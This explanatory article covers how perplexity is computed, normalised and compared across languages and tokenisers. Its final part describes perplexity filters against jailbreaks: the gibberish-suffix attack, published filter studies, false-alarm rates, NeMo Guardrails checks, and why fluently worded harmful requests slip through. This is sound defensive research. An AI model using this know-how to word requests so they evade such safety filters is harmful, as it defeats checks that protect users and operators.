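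A larger vocabulary leaves room for more languages. Yoruba's ratio falls from 2.55 with GPT-4's tokeniser to 1.85 with the one GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, which has twice as many entries. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal token counts are across 204 languages, where 0 would mean that every language needed the same number. The coefficient is 0.3287 for GPT-4's tokeniser and 0.2323 for GPT-4o's. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) tests one tokeniser design with different vocabulary sizes. The design needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokeniser in 50 of the 204 languages with 65,536 entries, and in 170 with 262,144.

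More efficient tokenisers tend to raise perplexity, because the same total surprisal is averaged over fewer tokens. If the GPT-4 and Gemma 4 tokenisers handle English about equally well, the Amharic figures imply that GPT-4's produces almost four times as many tokens as Gemma 4's for an Amharic text. A prompt with a perplexity of 887.32 under Gemma 4's tokeniser would then have a perplexity of about 5.7 under GPT-4's, for the same total surprisal.

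Vocabulary size affects perplexity even when a model has learned nothing. An untrained model that assigns every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 100,277 with GPT-4's tokeniser and 200,019 with GPT-4o's. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) points out that ranking such models by perplexity puts the one with the smallest vocabulary first, although all are equally untrained.

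### Guessing the bytes of an unfamiliar script

Byte fallback can give text in an unknown script a low perplexity, because some of the bytes are very easy to guess. The main Ethiopic block, which contains the letters for Amharic, has 384 positions in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Each character in the block takes three bytes. The first is always the same, the second has six possible values, and the third has 64.

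A model could learn only this pattern, without learning which letters are common or any Amharic words. If its vocabulary contained only single bytes for this script, its surprisal would be 0 bits for the first byte of each letter, 2.58 for the second and 6 for the third. That makes 8.58 bits per letter, or 2.86 per token, and a perplexity of 7.3. If every position in the block had its own token, a model that had learned the same thing would have a perplexity of 384. Real text also contains spaces and punctuation, but the principle is the same. A model may not need to learn the pattern in training, because the first few words of a long prompt reveal most of it.

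*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, reports in its appendix how GPT-2, which was trained on English, scored FLORES sentences in four languages. The table also gives approximate token counts, calculated by dividing the surprisal of a sentence by the average surprisal per token. The last column uses separate collections of test sentences and shows how often GPT-2 gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical variant. Guessing would be right half the time.

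| Language | Perplexity | Surprisal per sentence (nats) | Tokens per sentence | Grammatical sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 99.34 | 25 | 97% |
| Chinese | 32.83 | 277.67 | 80 | 54% |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 251.00 | 100 | 50% |
| Russian | 9.45 | 248.56 | 110 | 43% |

GPT-2 is almost always right on the grammar test in English and does no better than chance in Russian. Judged by perplexity, however, English would wrongly rank as its worst language and Russian as its best. Its total surprisal for a Russian sentence is 2.5 times as high as for the English original, but the Russian sentence has 4.4 times as many tokens, so the average surprisal per token is lower, and so is the perplexity. If the same Russian surprisal were spread over only 25 tokens, the perplexity would be about 18,000.

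Individual Russian tokens were easier for GPT-2 to predict than English ones. In *Apples to Apples?*, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.51 in Russian and 0.43 in English. This measure is 1 if the correct token is always the model's top guess and 0.5 if it is always the second. Many of the Russian tokens were probably letters rather than bytes, because GPT-2's vocabulary contains a number of single Russian letters. The next letter is much easier to guess than the next word, so splitting text into letters lowers perplexity in the same way as byte fallback.

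GPT-2 is an old model with a tokeniser built for English, but newer multilingual models can have the same problem. Russian also had the lowest perplexity of the four languages under BLOOM, whose documented training data contain no Russian. *Apples to Apples?* tests several alternatives to perplexity in its main experiments and favours the surprisal of the whole sentence.

Heavy splitting lowers perplexity, however, so it cannot explain a high value. If a language needs at least as many tokens as English for the same prompts and still has a higher perplexity, its total surprisal is also higher. If its perplexity is 887.32 and that of English is 40, its total surprisal is at least 1.84 times as high. Someone who knows the token counts can sometimes tell which language the model predicted worse, but the perplexities alone do not show by how much.

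### Per token or per word

So far, 887.32 has been a perplexity per token, but a figure of this size could also be per word. Schwartz and colleagues trained a model of St. Lawrence Island Yupik on text whose words a rule-based program had split into meaningful parts. The model's perplexity on the Gospel of John was 882.16 per word and 2.30 per character. Both figures measure the same predictions in different units, as do Brown and colleagues' figures per word and per character.

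The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between languages. With text split by Morfessor, a program that finds word parts automatically, perplexity per character was 2.31 for Inuktitut and 2.53 for English, which makes Inuktitut look slightly easier. Perplexity per word was 1,469 for Inuktitut and 49 for English. These figures imply that words averaged 8.7 characters in Inuktitut and 4.2 in English, so each Inuktitut word combines the surprisal of about twice as many characters. Neither comparison shows which language is inherently harder, because the models were trained on different amounts and kinds of text.

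### One strange prompt in the average

A published perplexity usually summarises many prompts, and the method of averaging can matter as much as the tokeniser. Suppose three prompts have perplexities of 20, 30 and 2,612. Their arithmetic mean is about 887, although none of the prompts is near that value and two are quite ordinary. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 116. Averaging the three prompts' surprisals per token and then exponentiating gives this lower figure.

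Both methods give every prompt the same weight. A researcher could instead divide the total surprisal of all the prompts by the total number of tokens, so that long prompts count for more. If the two ordinary prompts have 30 tokens each and the strange one has six, this gives a perplexity of 37. The same predictions can thus produce an average of 887, 116 or 37, and a researcher might report any of the three.

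Short prompts have noisy scores, so their arithmetic mean may depend mostly on a few outliers. One language's prompt set may contain more outliers, for instance because of misspellings or names in another script. The arithmetic mean also cannot be corrected afterwards for differences in token counts. If all three prompts took three times as many tokens with the same total surprisal, their perplexities would be 2.7, 3.1 and 13.8, with a mean of 6.5. Applying the earlier formula to the original mean would incorrectly give 9.61. The formula works for the geometric mean here because every prompt's token count changes by the same factor.

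Token ratios between languages also depend on how they are calculated. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* calculates a ratio for each pair of translated sentences and averages the results. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), a study of French and regional languages, divides the total number of tokens in the translation by the total in the English source. Very short sentences can affect an average of ratios much more than a ratio of totals, so the two papers' figures are not strictly comparable.

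### What a paper has to state

To interpret a perplexity of 887.32, a reader needs to know the following:

- The scoring model, including its exact version and whether it is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. If the prompts were meant for a different chatbot, the paper should name both models.
- The tokeniser. Model names are not a reliable guide, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o use different tokenisers while GPT-4o and the GPT-5 family share one. *The Invisible Language Tax* also found identical token counts for DeepSeek V3 and V4 on its texts.
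- The unit of normalisation and the part of the input that counts. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has one scorer for all the tokens in a prompt and another for only the target text at its end, as UK AISI's *Perplexity* documentation explains. Both produce something that a paper could call the perplexity of the prompt.
- The base of the logarithm. The exponentiation has to use the same base, and a mismatch is easy to make. Raising 2 to the power of 6.79 nats gives 111 instead of 887, and raising *e* to the power of 9.79 bits gives about 17,900. A paper that reports only an average surprisal of "6.79" has to say whether it means nats or bits.
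- The averaging method, preferably along with the spread of the individual scores or at least their median. In the example with three prompts, a median of 30 would immediately show that 887 is not typical.
- The test text, including the number of prompts, their length and whether the versions in different languages are translations of each other. If one language's prompts are news sentences and another's are requests for help with a crime, the subject matter may explain the difference.

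The most useful figure to add to a perplexity value is the number of tokens in each language. Multiplying that number by the natural logarithm of a perplexity pooled over all tokens gives the total surprisal. For example, 20 tokens with a perplexity of 887.32 have a total surprisal of about 136 nats.

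## What each way of normalising perplexity corrects

Normalising perplexity means expressing a model's surprisal per word, per byte or per some unit other than the model's tokens, so that scores can be compared across tokenisers or languages. Each unit removes some distortions and leaves others. Readers cannot tell the unit from the term "normalised perplexity" alone, and researchers have used the term for two formulas that can rank the same models in opposite orders.

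### Multiplying by the token ratio, or using it as a power

Meeus, Rathé and colleagues (2024), in *ChocoLlama*, adapted Meta's Llama 2 to Dutch in two versions. One kept the original tokeniser, and the other had a new Dutch tokeniser that needed 29.4 per cent fewer tokens for the same text. To compare them, the researchers multiplied perplexity by a ratio of token counts:

normalised perplexity = perplexity × (own token count ÷ reference token count)

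Taylor and McCoy use the same ratio as a power in their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, a comparison of 18 models on English Wikipedia text:

normalised perplexity = perplexity ^ (own token count ÷ reference token count)

The power formula from the previous section keeps total surprisal the same, whereas multiplying perplexity by the ratio of token counts does not. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one tokeniser produces twice as many tokens. If the model with fewer tokens has a perplexity of 16, the other has a perplexity of 4. The power formula correctly converts the 4 to 4² = 16, while multiplication gives 8.

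The largest correction in the benchmark was for Mixtral 8x7B, whose tokeniser produces 13.8 per cent more tokens than the reference, Llama 3's. The power formula raises Mixtral's perplexity by 21.6 per cent, from 4.10 to 4.99, while multiplication would raise it only to 4.67. This difference changes how Mixtral ranks against Gemma 3 27B, which has a normalised perplexity of 4.90 by the power formula and 4.84 by multiplication, and so comes out ahead only when the power formula is used.

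The choice of normalisation also affects a result in *ChocoLlama*, where Meeus and colleagues found that their two Dutch versions of Llama 2 ended training with similar normalised perplexities. Under the power formula, the version with the Dutch tokeniser would score better at any perplexity above about 2.3. That would agree with their benchmarks, where the chatbot built from that version did better.

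Both formulas express surprisal per token of a reference tokeniser. They can put two models on the same scale for one text, but the reference tokeniser may still split another language into much smaller pieces.

### One pair of translations in every unit

Suppose a model gives an English request and its translation the same total surprisal, 120 bits. The two versions have these invented lengths:

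| | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 | 60 |
| Words | 12 | 8 |
| Characters | 60 | 50 |
| Bytes | 60 | 150 |

The usual measures give the following results, where S is total surprisal in bits. A lower value means better prediction for every measure except information parity.

| Measure | Formula | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2 ^ (S ÷ tokens) | 256 | 4 |
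| Bits per word | S ÷ words | 10 | 15 |
| Bits per character | S ÷ characters | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Bits per byte | S ÷ bytes | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Sentence surprisal | S | 120 | 120 |
| Bits per English character | S ÷ characters in the English version | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Information parity | S of the English version ÷ S | 1 | 1 |

The translation looks much easier than the English by perplexity, easier by bits per byte, and harder by bits per character and per word. The two tie on the last three measures. All of these results are calculated correctly, and they differ because the measures normalise the same 240 bits in different ways.

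### Words, characters and bytes

Words, characters and bytes belong to the text, so their number does not depend on the tokeniser. Biderman and colleagues maintain a widely used program for testing language models, which reports perplexity per word, perplexity per byte and bits per byte for this reason. They also give a formula for converting an ordinary perplexity:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂(perplexity)

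The English request has 15/60 × 8 = 2.0 bits per byte, and the translation has 60/150 × 2 = 0.8. If two models with different tokenisers give a text the same total surprisal, they get the same number of bits per byte, so the measure allows models to be compared on one text. *Apples to Apples?* recommends bits per byte and bits per character for that purpose but not for comparing languages.

The same content also has different lengths in different languages. Words are the least consistent unit, as the Inuktitut figures showed, and a program that splits text at spaces would treat most Chinese sentences as a single word. Characters are inconsistent too, because a Chinese character often carries as much meaning as several English letters. Chinese therefore tends to have more bits per character even when the model predicts it well.

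Bytes introduce a further distortion, the byte premium, which is how many more bytes one language needs than another to write the same content:

byte premium = bytes in the translation ÷ bytes in the English version

In the example the byte premium is 150/60 = 2.5. It multiplies the ratio of bytes per character (3 to 1 for English) by the ratio of character counts (50 to 60). Khmer has a high premium partly because its letters take three bytes each. Chinese characters also take three bytes, but a Chinese text has so few of them that it can be shorter in bytes than its translations.

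If total surprisal is equal, the language with the higher byte premium gets fewer bits per byte. Multiplying by the premium removes this effect. In the example, 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, the same as for English. But this amounts to dividing the translation's surprisal by the length of the English version, so it requires parallel text. A language's average premium would only approximate the premium for a particular set of prompts.

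The unit also affects how evenly surprisal is spread within a text. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that reads single bytes with one that reads ordinary tokens, both with about a billion parameters. The byte model had near-zero surprisal at many positions and much higher surprisal at a few, mostly near the boundaries of word-like units. When the researchers averaged its surprisal over the bytes in each of the other model's tokens, most of the difference between the models disappeared. A score based on the most surprising part of a prompt may therefore change with the unit even if the average over the whole prompt does not.

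### Sentence surprisal and its relatives

Sentence surprisal is the total for a sentence, not divided by any length. On parallel text, the unit is the sentence's content, so it measures how many bits the model needed for the same content in each language. It works equally well for a paragraph or a whole prompt, as long as each language has a version with the same meaning.

Bits per English character divides every language's surprisal by the same English length, which makes short and long passages easier to compare without changing the order of the languages. Information parity is the ratio of the English surprisal to the other language's surprisal, so a value of 0.5 means that the other language takes twice as many bits as English. For the English-trained GPT-2 described earlier, the average sentence surprisals imply an information parity of 0.40 for Russian and Arabic and 0.36 for Chinese.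 For a whole collection, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, specify adding up the surprisals before dividing, so long sentences count for more than they would in an average of ratios.

The total surprisal still depends on the tokeniser even without the division. A model may learn a language better when its tokens are well chosen. Also, a string usually has several possible tokenisations, and its exact probability is the sum over all of them, but standard software scores only the one the tokeniser produces. Schaeffer and Koyejo note in a review of earlier work that this one usually accounts for almost all the probability, except for long, complex words and text unlike the training data. Both exceptions are more likely in low-resource languages, so the usual calculation may overstate surprisal slightly in those languages.

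### Comparing the units on real models

*Apples to Apples?* tested six measures on 50 small models with the GPT-2 architecture, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 81,920 entries. The languages were Arabic, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Korean, Polish, Russian and Turkish. Each model was trained on only one language, but the training texts, mostly film subtitles, were translations of each other. This removed the usual reason for one language to do better than another, which is that its training text is larger or covers different subjects.

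The experimenters scored FLORES sentences with each measure and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the length of the text. The correlation is 1 if scores always rise with length, −1 if they always fall, and 0 if they show no overall tendency to do either.

| Measure | Length | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Average surprisal per token | tokens | −0.93 |
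| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | 0.89 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Sentence surprisal | tokens | −0.19 |
| Sentence surprisal | characters | −0.38 |
| Sentence surprisal | bytes | 0.14 |

Higher is better for mean reciprocal rank and lower is better for the other measures, so the first five all favoured longer texts. Perplexity ranked the models with the smallest vocabularies first, regardless of language. Bits per character and bits per byte ranked Chinese last. The correlations for sentence surprisal were not statistically significant. The patterns were similar on two other collections of parallel text and in six larger models, each trained on about 400 million words of Arabic, Chinese or English.

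A measure that divides by length will correlate with it somewhat, but correlations around 0.9 mean that little else affects the ranking. The evidence that sentence surprisal is free of such bias is weaker, because with only ten languages, a measured correlation of −0.38 with the number of characters is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.3.

*Apples to Apples?* also tested nine multilingual models on Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. BLOOM's developers published the composition of its training data, so one can predict the order of the languages for that model. The data was 31.3 per cent English, 18.3 per cent Chinese and less than 1 per cent Arabic, with no Russian. Sentence surprisal was the only measure that reproduced this order. Bits per byte and bits per character put Chinese last, although it had the second-largest share of the training data among the four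 languages.

A language's share of the training text is a sensible but imprecise yardstick, because models may need more text to learn some languages as well as others. For models whose full training data are secret, including Llama and Qwen, the researchers could only check whether the main training language ranked first.

### Whether translations carry the same information

Comparing surprisal on parallel text requires assuming that sentences with the same meaning contain the same amount of information. Poelman and de Lhoneux question this assumption. Surprisal depends on the probability of the exact wording, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

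Their example is a Spanish question, *Sabe jugar al ajedrez*, with an invented perplexity of 20. One English translation, "Do you know how to play chess", has 22, and another, "Can you play chess", has 18. The model seems better at Spanish or at English depending on which translation is in the test set. A longer test set solves this only if the differences average out.

They propose checking this with several versions of each sentence. If four German versions all have higher surprisal than the English original, or all have lower, the order is consistent. If the English value falls between them, the comparison is ambiguous. Running the same check on averages over a whole collection is a more lenient test. Poelman and de Lhoneux trained small models on the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages and on United Nations documents in six. They tested six measures on these models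 and concluded that none is universally comparable.

*Apples to Apples?* repeated the test with English sentences and two independent German translations of each. The researchers then made two more German collections, one with the lower-scoring translation of each sentence and one with the higher-scoring translation. English had lower sentence surprisal than all four German collections. Which language had lower perplexity, however, could depend on the translation, especially for models with larger vocabularies. Sentence surprisal was also unstable in samples of 100 sentences or fewer, but became stable at about 500.

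However, this version of the test left out the freer paraphrases that Poelman and de Lhoneux had used. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that including them might have put the lowest-scoring German collection below English. It argues that paraphrases often differ in meaning, so a difference in surprisal between them is not an error. For example, "Can you play chess?" may be about whether someone has a board or is free to play, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is only about knowledge.

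This is a good answer for careful translations, but the comparison becomes less reliable when a translator softens an insult or explains a slang term, because the result is closer to a paraphrase. The figure of 500 sentences also comes from one pair of related languages. Detecting a large gap in surprisal should take fewer sentences, and detecting a small one may take more.

Poelman and de Lhoneux also object that if each language has its own model, the surprisals come from probabilities learned from different texts, so it is unclear what their difference means. They consider comparisons within a single multilingual model more defensible, because it has learned from all the languages together. This objection matters less for prompts, since researchers who study a chatbot's response to different languages are making comparisons within one model.

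### Models that have learned nothing

Schaeffer and Koyejo test measures by asking whether untrained models get equal scores. As the previous section explained, perplexity fails this test because an untrained model with a smaller vocabulary has a lower perplexity. Many researchers believe that bits per byte solves the problem, but it fails as well. For a model that gives every one of V tokens the same probability,

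bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens but increases the number of bits each one requires, and the two effects do not cancel out. With a vocabulary of 256 single bytes, the score is exactly 8 bits per byte. On English web text, it falls to 3.24 with 24,114 entries and rises again to 3.93 with about a million. Schaeffer and Koyejo repeated the calculation for other languages, training a separate tokeniser on 10 gigabytes of text for each.

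| Language | Vocabulary with the lowest score | Bits per byte there | Bits per byte with the largest vocabulary tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24,114 | 3.24 | 3.93 |
| French | 26,977 | 3.32 | 3.97 |
| Russian | 117,360 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| Hindi | 504 | 2.58 | 4.52 |
| Chinese | none found | – | 3.21 |

An untrained Russian model can score 1.83 bits per byte, partly because Cyrillic letters take two bytes each. That is almost as low as the 1.75 that Brown and colleagues' trained model achieved on English in 1992.

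Larger vocabularies barely reduce the number of tokens in Hindi text, which is unusual. Judging from the scores, a token covers 3.5 bytes on average with a vocabulary of 504 entries and only 4.0 with 262,144, the largest tested. This is probably because the tokenizers use GPT-2's rule for splitting text into words before merging, which cuts Hindi words at their vowel signs.

The scores are below 8 bits per byte because the tokeniser has learned from text, even though the model has not. Byte-pair encoding turns frequent strings into tokens, so randomly chosen tokens produce ordinary text more often than randomly chosen bytes do. A tokeniser that cuts text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes learns nothing, so an untrained model that uses it always scores 8 bits per byte.

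A low score is also weak evidence of ability in trained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied models of one design, trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenisers. They correlated the models' bits per byte on four benchmarks with their results on those benchmarks. The correlation was 0.02 for judging grammar, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming benchmarks, and −0.30 for school mathematics. A good predictor would give values close to −1. Random variation between training runs explains part of the weakness, but not most of it.

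They explain the mismatch by splitting the surprisal of a correct multiple-choice answer into two parts. The first is the surprisal of giving any of the offered answers, and the second is the surprisal of choosing the right one among them. Only the second part affects accuracy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the correct answer has an average surprisal of 135 bits under an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens. About 95 of those bits come from the first part and only 40 from the second. Among trained models too, changing the tokeniser mostly affected the first part.

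### Subtracting what token frequency explains

Another proposal, unigram-normalised loss, compares a model with a simple table of token frequencies. For each token, one subtracts the surprisal it would have if its probability were just its frequency, and then takes the average:

unigram-normalised loss = (S − surprisal from token frequencies alone) ÷ tokens

The subtraction is meant to compensate for the rarer tokens in a large vocabulary. If token frequencies alone gave 165 bits for the English request in the example and 240 for its translation, the results would be (120 − 165)/15 = −3 and (120 − 240)/60 = −2. English would then look better predicted, whereas perplexity gives the opposite result.

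Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that unigram-normalised loss is still divided by the number of tokens, so the tokeniser still influences it. They also re-examined the main evidence for the measure, a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character that Tao and colleagues reported in 2024. The 56 data points came from models of several sizes, and larger models do better on both measures. After subtracting the average for each model size, Schaeffer and Koyejo found a correlation of only 0.057. Bits per character was always lowest with the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 entries, while unigram-normalised loss was lowest with vocabularies of between 10,240 and 48,128 entries.

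### Why no measure can have every desired property

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that the problem has no complete solution. They start from three reasonable requirements for a measure that compares models with different tokenisers:

- Only the true probabilities of texts get the best expected score.
- If two models give every text the same probability, they get the same score, however their tokenisers split the text.
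- Untrained models get the same score, whatever their tokenisers.

Suppose that untrained models with tokenisers A and B give texts different probabilities, and that texts actually occur with the probabilities given by untrained model A. One can build a third model that uses tokeniser A but gives every text the same probability as untrained model B does. Untrained model A must score better than this third model, because only the true probabilities get the best score. The third model must score the same as untrained model B, because equal probabilities get equal scores. Untrained model A therefore scores better than untrained model B, which violates the requirement that they tie.

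The proof assumes that neither tokeniser loses any text and that a model can represent any set of probabilities, which no model of fixed size can do. Under these assumptions, no measure can meet all the requirements. Bits per byte meets the first two but does not make untrained models tie. Subtracting each tokeniser's untrained score makes them tie, but then two models whose probabilities match for every text can get different scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude that choosing a measure means choosing a research question.

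Sentence surprisal also fails the untrained test, since it is bits per byte multiplied by the number of bytes. Suppose the model in the 120-bit example has a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, so that an untrained version needs 16 bits per token. Its surprisal would be 240 bits for the English request and 960 for the translation. Training has halved the surprisal of the English and cut that of the translation by seven-eighths, so the two versions are now equally unexpected to the model. For research on whether a prompt is unfamiliar to a model as it is now, the total is more relevant than the improvement.

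### What a total cannot show

Sentence surprisal is the total for a whole message, not a measure of how strange each part is, so ranking different prompts by it would mostly rank them by length, as happened with the discussion posts and film reviews described earlier. Within one language, perplexity or bits per byte is better for finding strange prompts, because the prompts all share the same tokeniser and script.

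Between languages, a high total can have causes other than unfamiliarity. A translator may need a whole phrase for a technical term that is one word in English. Some languages also require writers to specify things that English leaves open, such as the speaker's gender or the degree of politeness, and this can add surprisal however well the model knows the language. *Apples to Apples?* accepts that sentence surprisal may combine how well a model has learned a language with how much information the language puts into a sentence, but still considers it the least biased of the common measures.

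Omissions have the opposite effect. If a translator leaves out half of a request, the translation's surprisal falls, and the model appears to predict the language better. This makes machine translation risky without human checking, because omissions may go unnoticed.

Rankings by sentence surprisal also varied more between test collections than rankings by the other measures did. *Apples to Apples?* describes this as a strength, because the result depends on the text and not just on the script or tokeniser. But a ranking based on encyclopaedia or news sentences may therefore not hold for harmful requests.

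### A procedure for prompts in several languages

A comparison of harmful prompts across languages needs harmless prompts as well. Without them, there is no way to tell whether a model finds harmful requests in Zulu unfamiliar or simply finds Zulu unfamiliar. The following procedure takes account of the problems above:

1. Write the harmful prompts in one language and pair each with a harmless one of similar length and form. A request for instructions to make a poison could be paired with a request for instructions to make a dye.
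2. Have skilled translators translate both kinds without adding, explaining or softening anything. Ask a different translator to produce a second version of at least some of them. Several hundred prompts of each kind are desirable.
3. Score all the prompts with the same model, the same treatment of the beginning-of-text marker and the same chat template, or none. Record the total surprisal of each prompt in bits, along with its tokens, characters and bytes.
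4. For each language, add up the surprisal of the harmful prompts and divide it by the total for their English versions. Do the same for the harmless prompts.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of prompt pairs, with replacement, and recalculating the ratios. Each draw should keep a prompt together with its translations.
6. Repeat the calculation with the alternative translations. If two languages change places, treat their order as undecided.
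7. Compare the ratio for harmful prompts with the ratio for harmless ones in the same language.

Suppose harmful prompts average 120 bits in English and 300 in Zulu, while harmless prompts average 100 in English and 250 in Zulu. Both kinds take 2.5 times as many bits in Zulu, so the model predicts Zulu much less well than English, but the increase is proportionally no larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

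If the harmful Zulu prompts averaged 420 bits instead, their ratio would be 3.5, or 1.4 times the ratio for harmless prompts. This would suggest that something about the harmful prompts makes them especially hard to predict in Zulu. Before attributing the difference to missing training data, a researcher should check whether the harmful prompts contain more technical terms that translators had to replace with long descriptions.

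## How perplexity filters work and what they miss

A perplexity filter checks each prompt before it reaches a chatbot and flags any whose perplexity is too high. Researchers proposed such filters in 2023 to detect attacks in which a program adds a string of gibberish to a harmful request. The filters are good at detecting that gibberish but bad at detecting harmful requests written in ordinary prose. They can also flag harmless prompts far more often in one language than in another.

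### From a score to a decision

A filter needs a scoring model, which can be the chatbot itself or a small model such as GPT-2. The filter compares the prompt's perplexity under this model with a fixed threshold. Prompts below the threshold go to the chatbot, and the operator can block those above it or send them to a further check. A threshold of 1,000 corresponds to an average of 6.91 nats, or 9.97 bits, per token. A prompt with the perplexity of 887.32 discussed earlier would pass this filter.

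A windowed filter scores the prompt in short stretches, or windows, and flags it if any window is above the threshold, so long harmless prompts are more likely to be flagged than short ones. If each harmless window independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 4.9 per cent for a prompt with ten windows and 22 per cent for one with 50. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further and marks individual tokens as suspicious, using the tokens around them as evidence.

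The threshold determines how many attacks the filter catches and how many harmless prompts it flags. An operator with examples of attacks can choose the value that best separates them from harmless prompts. Without such examples, the operator can score normal prompts and choose a value that nearly all of them stay below.

### Filters against machine-made gibberish

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published the attack that prompted this work. Their program searches for a string of tokens that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The strings look like random scraps of words, code and punctuation.

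Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used the program to generate 1,407 prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90 per cent scored above 1,000. The only ones that scored below 200 were unfinished strings that did not work as attacks. The researchers also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections of questions, instructions and programming tasks, along with 79 attack prompts written by people.

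They judged each filter by its F2 score, which combines recall, the share of attacks that the filter flags, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The formula gives recall more weight because the researchers considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. The best single threshold was 997, almost the same as 1,000. The researchers then trained a classifier that used the prompt's length in tokens as well as its perplexity.

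| Filter | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

Length helps because machine-made attacks are long, with a complete request plus the added string, while many harmless prompts with very high perplexity are very short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working machine-made attacks in the test set but none of the 23 written by people.

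In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a whole-prompt filter and one that used ten-token windows. Each of five chatbots scored the prompts sent to it. The researchers set the thresholds using AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests without added gibberish. The whole-prompt filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in the collection, and the windowed filter's was the highest perplexity of any window in those requests.

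The whole-prompt filter caught every machine-made attack on four of the five chatbots and 99 per cent of those on the fifth, and the windowed filter caught every attack on all five. But Jain and colleagues set the thresholds in a way that guarantees every plain AdvBench request passes. They were testing whether a filter can detect the added string, and left it to the chatbot to refuse the harmful request.

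### How often harmless prompts trigger the alarm

Jain and colleagues also ran their filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions. The table shows the share that each filter wrongly flagged:

| Chatbot | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

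The researchers round this to about one prompt in ten and call dropping that many untenable. They suggest treating high perplexity as a reason for further checks instead. The rates also differ a good deal between chatbots, although the rule for setting the threshold was the same for all of them. A threshold based on the highest score in a collection depends heavily on one prompt, the one the scoring model predicts worst.

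Alon and Kamfonas give no false-alarm rate for their threshold of 1,000, but their scores allow a rough estimate. If the threshold missed all the attacks written by people, it wrongly flagged between 20 and 90 of about 26,000 harmless test prompts, or less than 0.4 per cent. The rate is so much lower than in the other experiment because the scoring model, the threshold and the harmless prompts were all different. A false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how a filter would perform on another chatbot's users.

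Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can flag many more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a machine-made attack, and the filter catches it. At a false-alarm rate of 6.3 per cent, the filter also flags about 630 harmless prompts. At 0.2 per cent, it flags about 20.

In Alon and Kamfonas's data, the harmless prompts with high perplexity were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematical expressions, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. Some scored ten times as high as the attacks. One-word messages such as "yes", "thanks" and "continue" had no perplexity, presumably because their only token was not scored.

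A single typing error can be enough for a perplexity filter to flag a sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 has a perplexity of 136.60 on "This film is good" and 1,044.97 on "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would flag the misspelled sentence but pass "This film is bad", which has a perplexity of 237.38 and means the opposite of the original.

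NeMo Guardrails, a software library developers can use to add safety checks to a chatbot, includes two perplexity checks. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* explains that both score prompts with a large version of GPT-2. One flags a prompt if its beginning or end has a perplexity above a threshold, which is 1,845.65 in the example settings. The reasoning is that attacks typically have higher perplexity, according to NVIDIA's guide to the library, *Jailbreak protection*.

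According to NVIDIA's code reference *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, the other check divides the prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above a threshold. The example threshold is 89.79. Unlike an ordinary perplexity filter, this check is more likely to flag a prompt when its perplexity is lower. It could catch long attacks written in fluent prose, but it could also flag a long, well-written letter that a user wants the chatbot to correct.

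### Why fluent harmful requests pass

A perplexity filter measures how predictable a prompt's words are, and a harmful request can be as predictable as a harmless one. The text used to train language models includes crime reports, thrillers and chemistry textbooks, so a base model can predict a clearly worded question about making a poison about as well as one about making a dye. Fluent text scores low whatever its purpose, so a filter that flags only high scores lets fluent harmful requests through.

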